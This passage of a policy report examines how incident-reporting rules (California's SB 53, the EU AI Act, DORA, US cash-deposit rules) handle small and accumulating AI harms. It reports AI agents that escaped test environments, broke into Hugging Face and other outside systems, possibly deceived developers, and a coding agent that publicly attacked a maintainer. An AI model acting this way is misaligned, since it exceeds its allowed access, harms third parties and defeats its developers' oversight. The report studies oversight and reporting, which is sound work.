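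A risk threshold does not necessarily cover small harms either. The one in the calculation above applies only to mass-casualty attacks. A limit on expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, would cover harms of every size. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that 10,000 people die adds one expected death per year, while twenty accidents a year that kill one person each add twenty.

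OpenAI and Anthropic both estimate risk, but neither has adopted a risk threshold in this sense. OpenAI's governance framework describes estimates of severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the framework gives no maximum probability, and its tiers describe abilities. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

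Anthropic goes further in publishing its reasoning. Every three to six months, it must release a report that assesses the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Readers can dispute the report's conclusion, but Anthropic did not set in advance the kind of limit that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, but if that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

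### What companies promise about incidents and near misses

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some had made narrower promises. Google DeepMind, for example, aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This condition depends on what the model can do, so it could be met before anyone is hurt, but an accident with a less capable model would not meet it.

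All of these companies except xAI had also signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety, threats such as unauthorized access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company could use it to warn competitors about a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone. But the agreement is limited to national security and public safety, and the institute found it unclear exactly how companies use it.

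OpenAI has since published a governance framework that describes an internal plan for AI safety incidents, covering more kinds of event than the law requires the company to report. Reports of possible incidents can come from automated monitoring, employees, users or the press. Staff assess how severe each incident is, look for its root cause and then decide whether to report it outside the company. The framework does not mention near misses or repeated small failures, though such a plan could easily include them, and it does not give the severity levels that staff use.

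A company also has to monitor a model to notice its near misses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that reserves precautions such as monitoring for models above a certain ability has this weakness. If the company underestimates a model's ability, it loses both the precaution and the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

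OpenAI changed its practice although the break-in was far below its definition of severe harm. It now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for all models at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Hugging Face incident was probably only part of the reason, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

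In September 2026, OpenAI committed to something closer to near-miss reporting. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. An event can qualify because of how the model behaved, even if nobody was harmed. OpenAI released the framework with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

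The new framework followed an episode in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. The EU code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the episode did not fit either category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI conceded it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. The framework is voluntary and covers only misalignment. A model that gives thousands of people wrong advice because it is mistaken has not necessarily shown misalignment, so the framework might not cover small harms of that kind.

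Anthropic's policy has no section on incident reporting. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level, but version 3.4 omits this promise. Anthropic has still disclosed some incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed cases in which their models had accessed real organizations' systems during tests.

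Some near misses could still appear in Anthropic's risk reports, which must discuss noteworthy cases in which the company departed, even temporarily, from its stated precautions. If its internal monitoring failed for three days and nothing went wrong, the next report might have to mention the failure. Employees can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. Both channels depend on a departure from Anthropic's own rules, so neither would clearly apply if every precaution worked as described and a model still came close to causing serious harm.

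## Deepfakes, chatbot distress and test escapes judged by the AI rules

Three real cases show how SB 53 and the EU AI Act deal with harms that don't look like a single disaster. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created sexual images of people who had not consented, which did moderate harm many thousands of times. OpenAI found signs of severe mental distress in a small share of ChatGPT's users, which is an ongoing condition. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and reached outside systems, which did little known harm but could have done a lot.

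The table compares each case with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident and the EU's kinds of serious incident.

| Test | Grok images | ChatGPT distress | Test escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: theft of weights, with death or injury | No | No | No |
| SB 53: harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | No, behaviour not listed | No, behaviour not listed | Behaviour listed, but harm too small on the strict reading |
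| SB 53: loss of control, with death or injury | No | No | Control lost, but no known injury |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | No | No | Possible in some episodes |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Possible for some victims | Yes for some users, if a link is reasonably likely | No |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | No | No | No |
| EU: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Very likely | Unlikely | Possible, if agents copied personal data |
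| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | No | No | Doubtful |

None of the three clearly required a report in California.

### Grok's sexual images

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. Gomez and colleagues take this figure from AI Forensics, an outside research group. Thousands of users made the images without coordinating, and some of the images showed minors.

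SB 53 does not cover Grok's sexual deepfakes, however many there are. Nobody stole Grok's weights, and the model neither escaped xAI's control nor deceived the company. The law's remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk, applies only to listed behaviours, and making sexual images is not one of them. The law covers extortion only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, so it would not apply if a user blackmailed someone with an image.

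One image may meet the EU definition, because an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations does not have to be serious to count, and turning a real person's photograph into a fake nude probably breaches data-protection law. The EU's ban on systems that make such images came into force on 2 December 2026, after the peak, but it would make the same case simpler today.

Whether xAI had a duty to report is less clear. An image generator is not usually a high-risk system, so the duty would have to come from Article 55, which applies only if the underlying model has systemic risk. The Act also does not specify whether 6,700 images count as one incident or 6,700. A company could reasonably send one report about the feature, since thousands of separate reports would probably be of little use to a regulator.

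### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI published its figures voluntarily in October 2025. According to Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation.

The 0.07% probably does not include suicidal thinking. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a separate OpenAI figure of 0.15% for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the first figure included all of those users, it would be at least 0.15%. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.3 million people.

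Both figures describe a population in which serious harm is likely to occur, but they don't measure how much of that harm ChatGPT causes. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway, and talking to the chatbot may have helped some.

SB 53 had not yet taken effect when OpenAI published the figures, and it would not have required a report even if it had. Even a death would fall outside the law's four categories of reportable incident if the model had only given a distressed user bad answers.

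The EU definition covers a death or serious illness to which the chatbot contributed, and Gomez and colleagues note reports of both deaths and hospital admissions. But the percentage itself is not an incident, so OpenAI would have to identify individual cases, and the evidence may be spread over months of conversation. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. They point out that an interaction can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A developer that checks messages one at a time could therefore miss such a case until someone dies.

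### Models that left their test environments

According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments in several incidents in 2026, reached the open internet and attacked other websites and companies. By November, the Governor of California was citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, outside researchers found the RubyGems case, and Anthropic and Meta revealed other cases themselves.

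These incidents come closest to meeting SB 53's definitions, because its list of catastrophic behaviours includes both an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But on the strict reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm passes 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nothing of that size happened. On the wide reading, a developer would have to judge whether an incident could foreseeably have caused that much harm, which is hard for an attack that stopped early.

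The loss-of-control heading fits the events well, but it requires a death or bodily injury. California held that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. The deception heading does not require an injury, but a model can escape a test without deceiving anyone.

How EU law applies is also uncertain. If agents copied personal data, the copying may have infringed a fundamental-rights obligation, but a developer could argue that a model in an internal test is not yet an AI system covered by the Act.

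### California's proposals for incident reporting

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to these incidents in September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order cites AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. Kuang reports that Newsom used the order to ask state agencies how to extend the list of reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

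The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for expanded safety incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement does not specify which incidents would become reportable or what threshold would apply. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

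The simplest way to do what the September order called for would be to remove the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control heading. Test escapes would then be reportable as near misses. Legislators would also have to define "loss of control", which SB 53 leaves undefined. Without a definition, one developer might report every test in which a model ignored an instruction, while another might report only cases in which a model copied itself onto someone else's computers.

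This change would make no difference to the other two cases, because Grok and ChatGPT were under their developers' control throughout, and the people affected were using the products or appeared in their output. A broader expansion could include such harms, but the announcement is mainly about escapes and AI that designs its own successors.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues included the Grok images and the ChatGPT figures, but it predates the Hugging Face break-in. Its question, whether an incident needs an international response, sets a higher bar than a report to a national regulator. The team kept eight criteria from 27 candidate factors and applied them in order:

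1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates at once, whether or not harm has occurred.
4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents in a set period? If so, assess them together.
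5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident had one of three outcomes. "Escalate" meant that countries should coordinate a response, "alert" meant that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" meant that no international response was needed.

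| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexual deepfakes | Escalate |
| Researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
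| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Without the fourth criterion, the assessors would have judged the deepfakes one image at a time. They would probably also have discarded Moltbook if not for the eighth criterion, because it caused little actual harm.

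The order of the criteria also matters. In the ricin case, an attack with the poison could have killed many people, but nobody had confirmed that the accused got help from AI. Because the question about AI's role comes first, an uncertain answer can exclude a dangerous near miss before anyone reaches the eighth criterion. This may be the right result if AI had no real involvement, but investigators often need the information an alert would bring to find out whether it did.

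The school shooting is on the list because OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations. The framework excludes it because the AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause of the attack. A regulator might still want to know about it as a failure of the company's procedures.

The test has important limits. The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and decided the correct outcomes. It selected cases to cover different kinds of danger, so the share that escalated, five of ten, is not an estimate of how often AI incidents deserve an international response. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the ten are not fully independent. Because the list contains hardly any routine failures, it does not show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in daily use.

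Some judgements are also debatable. The espionage case escalated immediately under the third criterion, although human hackers using a coding tool do not obviously fit any of that criterion's three conditions. Gomez and colleagues varied some facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when an outcome would change. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with assessors from several organisations.

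### Four design patterns that miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and identified four patterns that could cause regulators to miss incidents. They based these conclusions on reading the laws and did not apply each law separately to the ten cases.

Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, even to events that call for action before harm occurs. For example, a developer that detects the theft of its model's weights can't see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can observe both the danger and its results. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

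The paper misstates SB 53 when it says that a theft of weights becomes reportable after "death, bodily injury, or property damage". The reporting section requires death or bodily injury, and property loss appears only in the wider definition for whistleblowers. Correcting this strengthens the paper's argument, because a thief could use stolen weights to destroy a company's computers without making the theft reportable.

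Other rules assess each incident on its own and so miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents by root cause, which could be a technical fault, a model's ability or the context of use, with a different time window for each. The cause is easy to identify for the Grok images but harder for influence campaigns, because the Russian ones left no sign in any AI developer's data. Journalists, intelligence agencies and independent auditors found them.

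A threshold can also be defined in law but impractical to test, like the EU's category of fundamental-rights infringements. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable substitutes before an incident occurs and testing them on past cases. For the deepfakes, a substitute might be the number of realistic nude images of identifiable people that a feature produces each day.

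The fourth pattern is to look for distinct events when the problem is an ongoing condition. OpenAI's distress figures have no start date, and no single conversation contains the problem. Gomez and colleagues give another example from Anthropic, where researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower users by weakening their own judgement or control, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

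### Harm in several categories at once

Only the deepfakes and the chatbot distress showed that the severity scale cannot combine categories. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework escalates only at level 4.

Yet the paper lists both cases as escalated because of their severity. It rates the combined deepfakes at level 4 to 5 in one passage, but says in another that they fell short of level 4 on the scale's numerical descriptions. The team probably relied on its own judgement that the harm was severe, partly because regulators had treated it that way. That judgement seems right, but an official who followed the written scale would have reached a different result.

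Adding the scores up is not a simple fix. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates incidents for severity, gives each one 30 scores covering several kinds of direct, indirect and inferred harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these scores as ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so a total of 12 could describe four moderate harms or three severe ones.

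A regulator could avoid adding up scores by using a rule such as "level 3 in three categories counts as level 4". This would have escalated any case with three moderate scores, and an official could apply it in a minute. It would still require a value judgement about how much humiliation equals a given physical injury, but the present scale also rests on such a judgement, because it gives the combination no extra weight.

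The scale also does not account for who suffers the harm. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion is much more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to someone testing the chatbot. Developers already try to detect users' ages and signs of mental illness, and Gomez and colleagues propose using that information to adjust severity scores.

### Watching a standing condition against a tolerated rate

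If any distress among ChatGPT users triggered a report, OpenAI would have to report every week. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting an abnormal change instead. Banks already do something similar when they compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alarm if losses exceed a set tolerance.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of n users each week, and the normal share with signs of psychosis or mania is r. The expected number of cases is n × r, and chance typically moves it by about √(n × r). The developer could report any week in which the count exceeds

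n × r + 3√(n × r)

With a million users and a rate of 0.07%, the expected number is 700 and the alarm sounds at about 780, so the developer would notice a rise of roughly 11%. With a sample of 100,000 users, the expected number is 70 and the alarm sounds at about 96, so the rate would have to rise by more than a third to set it off. A small companion-chatbot company might never have enough users to notice a moderate change, even if its product were more dangerous than ChatGPT.

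If the developer compared each month only with the previous one, such a rule would miss a rate that grew by 2% a month, even though that rate would double in about three years. The baseline therefore has to stay fixed for a time, or the rule has to cover sustained increases as well as sudden ones, as Gomez and colleagues suggest.

A change in measurement can look like a change in harm. If a new detector finds 20% more of the users who are in distress, the recorded rate rises by 20% as soon as the developer switches to it. To tell the two kinds of change apart, the developer would need to run the old and new detectors side by side for a while.

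Regulators would also have to choose between measuring the rate of bad responses and the total number. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots responded badly to people in the United States who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They scaled up ChatGPT's user numbers to include other chatbots, then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's own tests suggested that the share of undesirable answers fell from about 60% to 8% as it released better models.

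| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

A tolerance for the share of bad answers would have shown a large improvement, while a tolerance for the total would have raised an alarm. Both results are useful, because the products became safer per conversation while more people received bad answers. The figures are very rough. They assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the true share of bad answers was probably lower because OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and could not classify the trend in another 32% of their simulations.

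Better monitoring would need data that only the developers have, collected continuously and in the same way by each of them. OpenAI counts signs of psychosis and suicidal planning, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so their figures cannot be combined. A regulator would need common definitions, regular counts from every large developer, and the number of users or conversations each count is drawn from. Data on outcomes such as hospital admissions would have to come from health records. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers to monitor their models after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, does not specify how to analyse the results, a gap that a tolerance could fill.

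The word "tolerance" is uncomfortable here because, if the baseline is 500,000 people a week, a steady 500,000 never triggers a report. The method detects only deterioration, so a regulator who thinks the existing level is too high has to set a target for reducing it. If regulators let developers choose their own baselines, the company with the worst starting point will get the most generous limit.

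### A law that already counts small events

California already collects this kind of data about driverless cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, even if no one is injured. They must also report each year how many miles the cars drove autonomously, which lets officials calculate a collision rate.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the news. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose because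 of the publicity. A regulator who relied on the news would have wrongly thought that the danger was growing.

Most of the driverless-car incidents that do reach the database appear to be small. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 of them from 2014 to 2025, using existing severity ratings. Of these, 33 were rated "negligible" and 39 "minor", or 96% in total. Three were rated "substantial" and none "severe".

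To compare trends, Abraham and colleagues gave a negligible incident a weight of 1, a minor one 3 and a substantial one 10. With those weights, the 72 negligible and minor incidents account for 150 of the 180 points, so a rule that counted only substantial incidents would miss 83% of the total harm.

However, the ratings are poor evidence about physical harm, because they describe an incident's impact on national security. Fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 are not among the three substantial incidents, so they must have received a rating of negligible or minor. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a proper injury scale. The 96% figure therefore does not establish that most driverless-car incidents are harmless. A threshold can exclude a death if its severity scale does not measure physical harm.

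### What databases count as one incident

Any count of AI incidents also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has an unusually explicit rule for this. It counts one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, investigations and recalls. It counts incidents separately if they are distinct occurrences of the same kind or if different companies cause the same type of harm.

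They needed the rule to combine three public databases. Their software grouped similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model then judged which ones described the same incident. They had the model keep records separate when in doubt, because a mistaken merger would erase an incident, whereas a missed one would only leave a duplicate. This produced 9,001 incidents, and the main analysis used 1,901 of them.

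By this rule, the Grok deepfakes are probably one incident, since they form a continuous episode involving one system and one company. The test escapes are many incidents because each happened separately. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the distress among ChatGPT users, which covers hundreds of thousands of people. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in which a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. That is also one incident, so a simple count gives it the same weight as the ChatGPT entry.

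Other databases use different rules for what counts as one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week later about the same event may appear as a new incident. The AI Incident Database uses human editors, who sometimes group related events under one heading.

Totals can differ enormously depending on the source and how harms are counted. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found three individual cases in the OECD's database, which they counted as four instances of harm. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, which represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries about broad patterns. The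 estimate from user numbers was 4 million conversations. A threshold of 50 would exclude the OECD figure and include the other two, although all three describe the same problem.

These databases depend heavily on journalists and outside researchers because companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that AI companies' filings to US securities regulators reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings have their own severity threshold, since a company must disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and unreliable software, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. Such harm is spread so widely that no single victim is likely to sue, so it seldom becomes a financial risk the company must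 disclose.

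## Banks and chemical plants: rules that add small events together

None of the AI laws described so far has a general rule for adding small harms together. Such rules are common in finance and chemical safety. European banks must sometimes treat several computer failures as one incident, American banks must add up a customer's cash deposits for the day, and European chemical plants must add up their stocks of different dangerous substances. The banking rules also give some idea of how burdensome it is to add events together, and of what can go wrong when firms report too much.

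### Six criteria instead of one

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to report major computer failures and cyberattacks. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours later, and a final report on the root cause is due within a month after that.

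*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of six criteria.

| Criterion | Main ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, or repeated complaints from different clients |
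| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a system that supports an important function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with regulations |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

These numbers are far lower than those in the American AI laws, and a firm can measure most of them within hours. Using both a percentage and an absolute number also accounts for firms of different sizes. For a bank with 5 million clients, 10% would be 500,000 people, so the limit of 100,000 applies first.

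A successful break-in that may lead to data losses counts as major by itself. According to the regulation's preamble, intrusions can have serious consequences even when their impact is not yet known. A bank therefore has to report such a break-in before it knows what the intruder took. Under SB 53, by contrast, a theft of model weights becomes reportable only after a death or injury.

Requiring two criteria filters out many trivial events, such as a three-hour failure at night that inconveniences 200 people. But each criterion is still all-or-nothing, so an outage that affects 9% of clients, lasts 110 minutes and costs €95,000 meets none of the three it falls just short of.

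### When repeated incidents count as one

DORA's aggregation rule applies to incidents that are too small to be major individually. A firm must treat them as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

1. They have occurred at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Together, they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such patterns every month. The smallest firms, and some others with simplified obligations, are exempt.

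Suppose 800,000 of a bank's clients use its payment app, and the same software fault takes the app down four times in five months. The regulation doesn't specify how to combine the figures, so this calculation adds them.

| | Each outage | After three | After four | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | 25,000 (3.1%) | 75,000 (9.4%) | 100,000 (12.5%) | More than 10% |
| Downtime | 45 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours | More than 2 hours |
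| Cost | €30,000 | €90,000 | €120,000 | More than €100,000 |

No single outage meets any criterion. After three outages, the total downtime meets one criterion, which is not enough. The fourth makes the series a major incident, which the bank has to report. If the outages hit the same 25,000 clients every time, the bank could argue that only 3.1% of its clients were affected, but the downtime and the cost would still make the series a major incident.

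According to the preamble, the rule exists because recurring incidents with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. The fault in the example is worth reporting mainly because the bank has failed three times to fix it.

Gomez and colleagues took the idea of grouping AI incidents by root cause from DORA. If SB 53 had a similar rule, the result would change for the 30 extortion campaigns in the earlier example, which exploited the same flaw in a model and cost $50 million each. If at least 21 of them happened within six months, their combined cost would exceed $1 billion.

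How many events a firm has to combine depends on how broadly it defines a cause. DORA's reporting form has five general categories: malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events. System failures caused half of the major incidents in 2025, so a bank that treated "system failure" as a single cause would have to combine unrelated events, while one that recorded the exact line of faulty code might never combine any. The word "apparent" at least means a firm can't wait for a complete investigation before it looks for a pattern.

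The time limit also leaves a gap, because a fault that recurs every seven months never satisfies the first condition, however many years it continues. Unlike the trend tests used for medical devices, the rule needs no estimate of the normal failure rate. This makes it easy to apply, but it cannot detect a slow increase in failures that remain small in total.

The largest gap is that each firm adds up only its own incidents. If a supplier's fault briefly disrupts 40 small banks, each bank compares the disruption with its own thresholds, and possibly none reports it. About 29% of the major incidents in 2025 originated with suppliers or other outside organisations. AI would have the same problem if thousands of businesses used one model and each saw only a few of its errors. The duty to add up the errors would have to fall on the model's developer, or on a regulator that received reports of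 smaller incidents from all the businesses.

An EU cybersecurity regulation reproduced by Springlex (2024) uses nearly the same wording. It also combines incidents that occur at least twice in six months with the same apparent root cause, but only if together they meet the criterion for financial loss. Repeated failures that annoyed millions of users but cost the company little would not count.

### What the banks say about the burden

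Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, not counting about 15% of notified incidents for which no final report had arrived by February 2026. More than 60% came from banks. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and about half cost less than €1,000 or had no reported cost. The cost figures are probably too low, since firms seem to have left out staff time they should have counted.

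The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms limited the damage by detecting problems early. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks, thinks the thresholds are too low. The figures are consistent with both. For example, a two-hour outage that staff successfully contain before most customers wake up can still meet two criteria, even though it is trivial to the regulator.

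AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), written after six months of reporting, complained that some national authorities had told banks that incidents the rules required them to report were not really major. Large banking groups met the geographical criterion with events that hardly mattered, because they have branches in many countries. AFME asked the EU to abolish the rule on recurring incidents, which it considered complex, expensive and of little use for managing major incidents. It argued that authorities could find trends in incidents with "other data analysis tools", but did not explain where the data would come from if banks no longer reported it.

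A year later, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) pointed out that the number of reports understates the work. A bank has to assess every incident to decide which ones it must report, and this takes staff in several offices around the clock. The number of reports understates the work even more under any rule that adds small events together, because firms have to record events that may never matter.

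AFME also gives the average as 0.18 reports per firm per month, but the correct figure is 0.18 per year. Banks report more than most firms, yet they average only 0.57 reports a year, or roughly one every 21 months. The largest banks no doubt report much more often. Spread evenly over 27 EU countries, 3,383 incidents come to about 125 per country per year, and a competent regulator should be able to read that many.

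The supervisors' report doesn't separate recurring incidents from single ones, so these figures don't show how many reports the rule that AFME wants to abolish produced, or whether any of them led a bank to fix something.

Under DORA, firms may report significant cyber threats that have not yet caused harm, but they don't have to. A threat is significant if it is likely to materialise, could affect important functions, and could meet certain criteria for a major incident. AFME wants these reports to stay voluntary. It expects frontier AI to reveal hundreds or thousands of threats, and warns that requiring firms to report them all would overwhelm the authorities.

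### Splitting cash deposits

Rules about cash deposits show better than rules about software failures what happens when somebody wants to stay below a threshold. People can choose how much cash to deposit and on which day, but a bank can't control when its software fails.

American banks must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set this threshold in 1972, and people who wanted to avoid the reports soon began splitting their money into smaller sums. The Treasury responded in 1987 with an aggregation rule, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The current version, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must count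 transactions at all its branches together.

Suppose a drug dealer has $27,000 in cash and makes three deposits of $9,000.

| Where and when | Must a bank file a cash report? |
|---|---|
| Three branches of one bank, on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are connected |
| One branch, on three different days | No |
| Three different banks, on the same day | No |

The dealer can avoid the aggregation rule by spreading transactions across days or banks. American law therefore also bans splitting, or "structuring," transactions to evade the report, under eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*. The definition of structuring, which QuickCEN reproduces, covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. The ban has no time window, but someone has to prove that the purpose was evasion. A restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 every Friday because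 that is what the restaurant earns does not violate it.

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if they suspect that a customer is splitting deposits to avoid the cash report. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). In fiscal 2023, about 1.31 million reports related to splitting, ABA Banking Journal reported. Many of the customers may be innocent, but even if only one in ten of these reports was right, more than 100,000 in a year would describe real attempts to stay below a threshold that has had an aggregation rule for decades.

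For AI incidents, the counterpart would be a ban on splitting one failure into several records to avoid reporting it. The ban would cover a developer that assigned the same fault to a different model version each week. Like the cash rule, it would catch only deliberate splitting. A developer would not violate it if teams in London and San Francisco each recorded half of a problem and never shared their records, so an aggregation rule would also be needed.

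Adding up cash transactions is quite expensive. A bank teller who accepts $4,000 can't know whether the same person will deposit another $7,000 at a different branch that afternoon. One large bank told GAO that it records who is making any deposit of $500 or more, and others do so for every transaction. Three large banks read the same rules differently and don't collect this information below $10,000. The combined reports can also be hard to use. Officials told GAO that some large ones mix unrelated transactions, and one bank had come across reports with more than 750 parties.

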